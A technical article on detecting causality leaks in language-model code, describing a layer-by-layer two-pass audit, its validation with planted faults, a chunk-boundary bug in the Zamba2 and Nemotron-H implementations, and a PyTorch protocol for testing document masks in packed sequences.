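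*[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* gives another example, which it fixes in the Transformers library's code for Qwen3.5. The recurrent layers used their cached state only when the program processed a single new token. If it processed several at once, they restarted from zero and ignored the earlier text. The first of 16 new tokens therefore got a different output than it would have if processed alone. Replacing the 16th token would not have exposed this, because the layers would have restarted from zero in both runs.

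The disadvantage is that the two runs have different shapes, so rounding can make their results differ. Randomness can cause much larger differences. In the PyTorch forum thread *Transformer Decoder Peeking into the Future Despite Subsequent Mask?*, a user ran a decoder on a target sequence of 20 positions and again on its first 10. The outputs for those 10 positions differed despite a causal mask, and the user suspected that PyTorch applied the mask after softmax.

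Active dropout could produce the same symptom. By default, PyTorch's transformer module starts in training mode with a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout then sets each affected number to zero with a probability of 10% and divides the surviving numbers by 0.9. A value of 12.69 might become 14.1 in one run and 0 in the next, even though the input is the same. Any single number has an 18% chance of being dropped in one run but not the other. With 100 numbers, the chance that both runs drop exactly the same ones is about two in a billion.

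Running the full sequence twice without changing it shows whether the outputs vary for reasons other than later tokens. Dropout is one such reason, and calling `model.eval()` turns it off. If changing the later tokens then alters earlier outputs only by about the size of rounding error, the difference is harmless. A much larger difference would point to a leak.

The forum user also printed the average difference, in which positive and negative values can cancel. The largest absolute difference is a safer measure.

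### The two-pass audit

Kim and colleagues turned the changed-token test into an audit that also finds the layer where a leak begins. It has four steps:

1. Create a random sequence of $T$ tokens and a copy in which only the last token is different.
2. Run the model on both sequences with caching turned off, and record the vectors after every layer.
3. For each layer $\ell$, find the largest difference between the two runs at any position except the last:

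$$\Delta_\ell = \max_{i < T,\; c} \left| h_{\ell,i,c} - h'_{\ell,i,c} \right|$$

4. Report the first layer where $\Delta_\ell$ is above a threshold, normally $10^{-6}$. If there is none, the audit found no leak.

Here $h_{\ell,i,c}$ and $h'_{\ell,i,c}$ are the $c$-th numbers in the vector at position $i$ in the two runs. The audit took less than half a second on an ordinary processor for a model with 135 million parameters.

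Kim and colleagues tested the audit by planting leaks in eight public models, including attention models, recurrent models and hybrids. They wrote eight kinds of fault. Some shifted a layer's output by one position, and others added an average over the whole text, normalized over all positions or summed from right to left. They placed each fault at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model, for a total of $8 \times 8 \times 3 = 192$ trials. The audit identified the exact layer in all of them.

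Without planted faults, all eight models had a difference of exactly zero in every layer. For four of them, Kim and colleagues also confirmed that every bit matched. This agrees with the floating-point argument and means a developer can set the threshold very low without false alarms.

The audit locates weak leaks less precisely. In one model, Kim and colleagues reduced the strength of a planted leak in steps. Below a certain strength, the audit still detected the leak but placed it in a later layer, because the signal had to grow before it crossed the threshold. At a strength of $10^{-11}$, the leak disappeared from the 32-bit numbers. In a model called LFM2, the audit identified the wrong layer even at a strength of 0.1, for reasons that remain unclear.

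### How the audit compares with other methods

Kim and colleagues tried six other methods on 96 of the planted faults, spread over four models. They tested the cache comparison on only one of these models.

| Method | Passes through the model | Faults found | Exact layer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass audit | 2 forward | 96 of 96 | 96 of 96 |
| Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 96 of 96 | 96 of 96 |
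| Changed last token, final outputs only | 2 forward | 96 of 96 | 0 |
| Several replacement tokens, final outputs only | 4 forward | 96 of 96 | 0 |
| Shuffled second half, loss on the first half | 2 forward | 71 of 96 | 0 |
| Mask inspection | none | 0 of 96 | 0 |
| Cached generation against one full pass | 17 forward | 24 of 24 | 0 |

The shuffling method missed all 24 faults that reached only one position ahead. The last prediction it checks is two places before the shuffled half, so a leak of one position cannot carry information from that half to the prediction. The cache comparison wrongly flagged a correct model because it found a difference of 0.000185, above the threshold of 0.0001. Planted faults caused differences of around 10, so a higher threshold would have separated them from the correct model.

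The experiment's design made it impossible for mask inspection to find any of the planted faults. The faults altered each layer's output after attention had finished, which left the mask untouched. The inspection also looked only for a setting named "causal" or "is_causal" with the value false, and did not read the mask itself.

The experiment proves that a model can leak while its mask settings are correct, but it doesn't measure how often reading masks would catch real mistakes. Kim and colleagues began this work after finding three faults in their own software. One was an attention function that read neighbors on both sides instead of only earlier ones, which printing the mask might have revealed.

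The perfect score for finding the faulty layers is also less surprising than it looks, since each fault altered the same output that the audit records. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tests detect leaks as well as their audit does, and that gradients locate them as well. But unlike gradients, the audit needs no backward pass and works with quantized weights and kernels that have no derivatives.

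### A clean result from a model that ignored its input

Three models in the Falcon-H1 family first appeared to pass, with a difference of zero in every layer. But when Kim and colleagues planted 24 faults in each model, the audit detected none of them. The models had loaded incorrectly and produced identical outputs for different inputs, so the difference would have been zero even if they leaked.

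Kim and colleagues now accept a clean result only if the audit can find planted faults in the same loaded model. They later obtained a clean result from a Falcon-H1 model that did respond to its input. But their method of planting faults did not work on that model, so they treat this and some other clean results as provisional.

### Leaks that begin at a chunk boundary

The eight clean models had each processed only 48 tokens. Many recurrent layers process text in chunks of 128 or 256 tokens, and the code that passes information between chunks never runs on a shorter text. A sliding window longer than the text also goes untested, because the layer then works like ordinary causal attention.

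Kim and colleagues therefore read the Transformers library's code for six hybrid or recurrent model families that compute a Mamba-2 recurrence in chunks. Four versions of the code combined the chunks in the same way, while those for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H did it differently. Tests on longer texts then found leaks in these two models but none in the models that used the other versions.

In Zamba2, with 1.2 billion parameters and chunks of 256, changing the token at position 400 altered outputs from position 256 on, counting from 0. The largest change was 0.011. In Nemotron-H, with 8 billion parameters and chunks of 128, Kim and colleagues changed the last token of texts of different lengths:

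| Length of text | Largest change at earlier positions |
|---|---|
| 64, 127 or 128 | 0 |
| 192 | 0.745 |
| 256 | 0.310 |
| 384 | 0.320 |

A test input has to exceed the chunk length by more than one token. Zamba2 still appeared clean at 257 tokens because the second chunk contained only the token that the test had changed. The audit compares the other positions, which were all in the first chunk, and the fault does not affect that chunk. The leak appeared at 320 tokens, the next length tested.

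### A sum over the wrong chunks

The recurrence compresses each chunk into a state and passes it on to later chunks. Let $s_k$ be the state that chunk $k$ would produce by itself. Let $d_k$ be the factor by which chunk $k$ shrinks any state that passes through it. This factor depends on the tokens in the chunk. The correct states entering the second and third chunks are

$$\text{into chunk 2: } s_1, \qquad \text{into chunk 3: } s_2 + d_2 s_1.$$

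The faulty code multiplies the right numbers but adds them along the wrong dimension of the table. Working through the published lines for a text of three chunks gives

$$\text{into chunk 2: } s_1(1 + d_2 + d_2 d_3), \qquad \text{into chunk 3: } s_2(1 + d_3).$$

The state entering chunk 2 now contains $d_2$ and $d_3$, which depend on tokens in chunks 2 and 3. Suppose $s_1 = 10$, $s_2 = 4$ and $d_2 = 0.5$, and replacing a token in chunk 3 changes $d_3$ from 0.5 to 0.1.

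| Code | $d_3$ | Into chunk 2 | Into chunk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Correct | 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty | 0.5 | 17.5 | 6 |
| Faulty | 0.1 | 15.5 | 4.4 |

The state entering chunk 1 is zero in both versions, so the leak starts at the first chunk boundary. The faulty code also drops $s_1$ before chunk 3, so it would give wrong results on long texts even if causality were not required.

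When Kim and colleagues replaced these lines with the ones used for Mamba-2, the difference fell to exactly zero in both models. For Zamba2, they also reproduced the leak with random weights, which shows that the code caused it, not training.

### How far the finding goes

Zamba2 and Nemotron-H contain identical copies of the faulty lines, so this is one mistake that reached two models, which is little evidence of how common such mistakes are. The faulty code is a slower version that the library uses when optional fast kernels are missing, as on any computer without a GPU. Kim and colleagues could not test the fast kernels, so servers that use them may not have the leak.

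The paper is a preprint and reports no response from the library's maintainers. Kim and colleagues submitted a report and a fix for Zamba2, and first disclosed the Nemotron-H error in the paper itself. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the library's release notes, lists a later rewrite of the Mamba-2 chunk computation. The entry's title describes a different way to calculate the sum and mentions no causality error, so it does not confirm the finding.

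The release notes do list repairs for two other models. UMT5, a multilingual relative of T5, had non-causal self-attention in its decoder. For Doge, the library now always builds the causal mask to keep one of PyTorch's attention functions causal. These entries show that released model code can lose causality, but they are not evidence about Zamba2 or Nemotron-H. The evidence for those two is fairly strong even without confirmation, because the code is public and the repair removed the leak completely.

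Kim and colleagues propose that developers publish audit results with every new architecture. These results would include the largest difference in each layer, the threshold and number format, the test length compared with the chunk and window lengths, and the outcome for planted faults.

### Very small differences

A small nonzero difference is harder to interpret. Two other hybrid models, Granite 4.0 and a small version of Jamba, showed differences of about 0.00001. Repeated runs gave the same values, so random noise was not the cause.

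Kim and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to one token's starting vector and measured the effect on earlier positions. The effect of a real leak should grow with the noise.

| Size of noise | Qwen3 | Granite | Jamba | Zamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.000013 | 0 | 0.000025 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.000015 | 0 | 0.00012 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.000011 | 0.000015 | 0.0075 |

Only Zamba2's response grew clearly, so Kim and colleagues attributed the others to numerical error. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why forbidden content changed any bits at all. One possible reason is that Granite and Jamba both use mixtures of experts. A changed token may go to a different expert, which then has one more token to process. The new array shape can alter the rounding for other tokens, even though they receive no meaningful information. In such a model, the guarantee may hold in exact arithmetic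 even though the floating-point results are not identical.

A flat response does not rule out every real leak. If tokens compete for an expert, more noise may have no effect until one token displaces another, which would normally cause a jump much larger than 0.00001.

### A protocol for packed documents

The same method can test whether a document mask works. Suppose a model has recurrent chunks of 256 tokens, sliding windows of 512 and convolutions of width 4. Documents A and B can then have 1,300 tokens each, which makes both longer than two windows and puts the boundary between them inside a chunk.

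1. Put the model in evaluation mode, turn caching off and use 32-bit numbers. Supply the document boundaries exactly as the training program does.
2. Run the packed sequence twice without changing it. Every difference should be zero. If not, find the source of the randomness first.
3. Replace every token of A with a different one. Keep A's length, the position ids and any separators the same, and do not introduce new separators, because the program may use them to find the boundaries.
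4. Compare B's vectors after each layer, and then B's final outputs. The largest difference should be zero everywhere. Also confirm that A's own vectors have changed, since otherwise the model may be ignoring its input.
5. Plant a leak by adding the average over all 2,600 positions to the output of one middle layer. The difference in B should be zero before that layer and nonzero from there on.
6. Remove the planted leak and run the comparison without the document boundaries. B should now change. If it does not, the test cannot detect the mistake it is looking for.

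In PyTorch, the comparison in steps 3 and 4 takes a few lines. `layers` is the list of the model's layers, `boundaries` holds the document boundaries, and `packed` and `changed` are the two versions of the sequence.

```python
def layer_outputs(tokens):
    saved = []
    def save(module, args, output):
        out = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        saved.append(out.clone())
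    hooks = [layer.register_forward_hook(save) for layer in layers]
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(tokens, use_cache=False, **boundaries)
    for hook in hooks:
        hook.remove()
    return saved

for first, second in zip(layer_outputs(packed), layer_outputs(changed)):
    print((first[:, 1300:] - second[:, 1300:]).abs().max().item())
```

Invalid numbers (NaN) need a separate check. The comparison "NaN > 0.000001" is false, so a program that only applies a threshold would count a NaN difference as a pass.

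If a model runs the same layer several times in one pass, the code above records every run, so the list of results no longer matches the list of layers one to one. According to Hugging Face's *Zamba2*, for example, that model applies shared transformer layers after every six Mamba blocks.

A single clean comparison is not enough, so the developer should repeat the test under other conditions:

- Use several random texts, and move the boundary so that it falls exactly between two chunks (with 1,280 tokens in A, for example).
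- Change B and compare A, which matters most for bidirectional models.
- Use a batch with at least two rows, because the Transformers library looks for restarted position ids only when the batch has one row.
- Test every set of kernels that training or deployment will use.
- Repeat the test in training mode, where batch normalization and some routing methods behave differently. Setting the same random seed before each run gives both runs the same dropout, as long as their shapes match.

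A separate test can check whether packing preserves B's outputs by comparing B in the pack with B alone. The shapes differ, so the developer has to allow for rounding. The position ids must also match unless the model's position encoding depends only on distance. This comparison can reveal errors that replacing A with another text of the same length would miss, such as position ids that fail to restart in a model like GPT-2, because the replacement leaves those ids unchanged.
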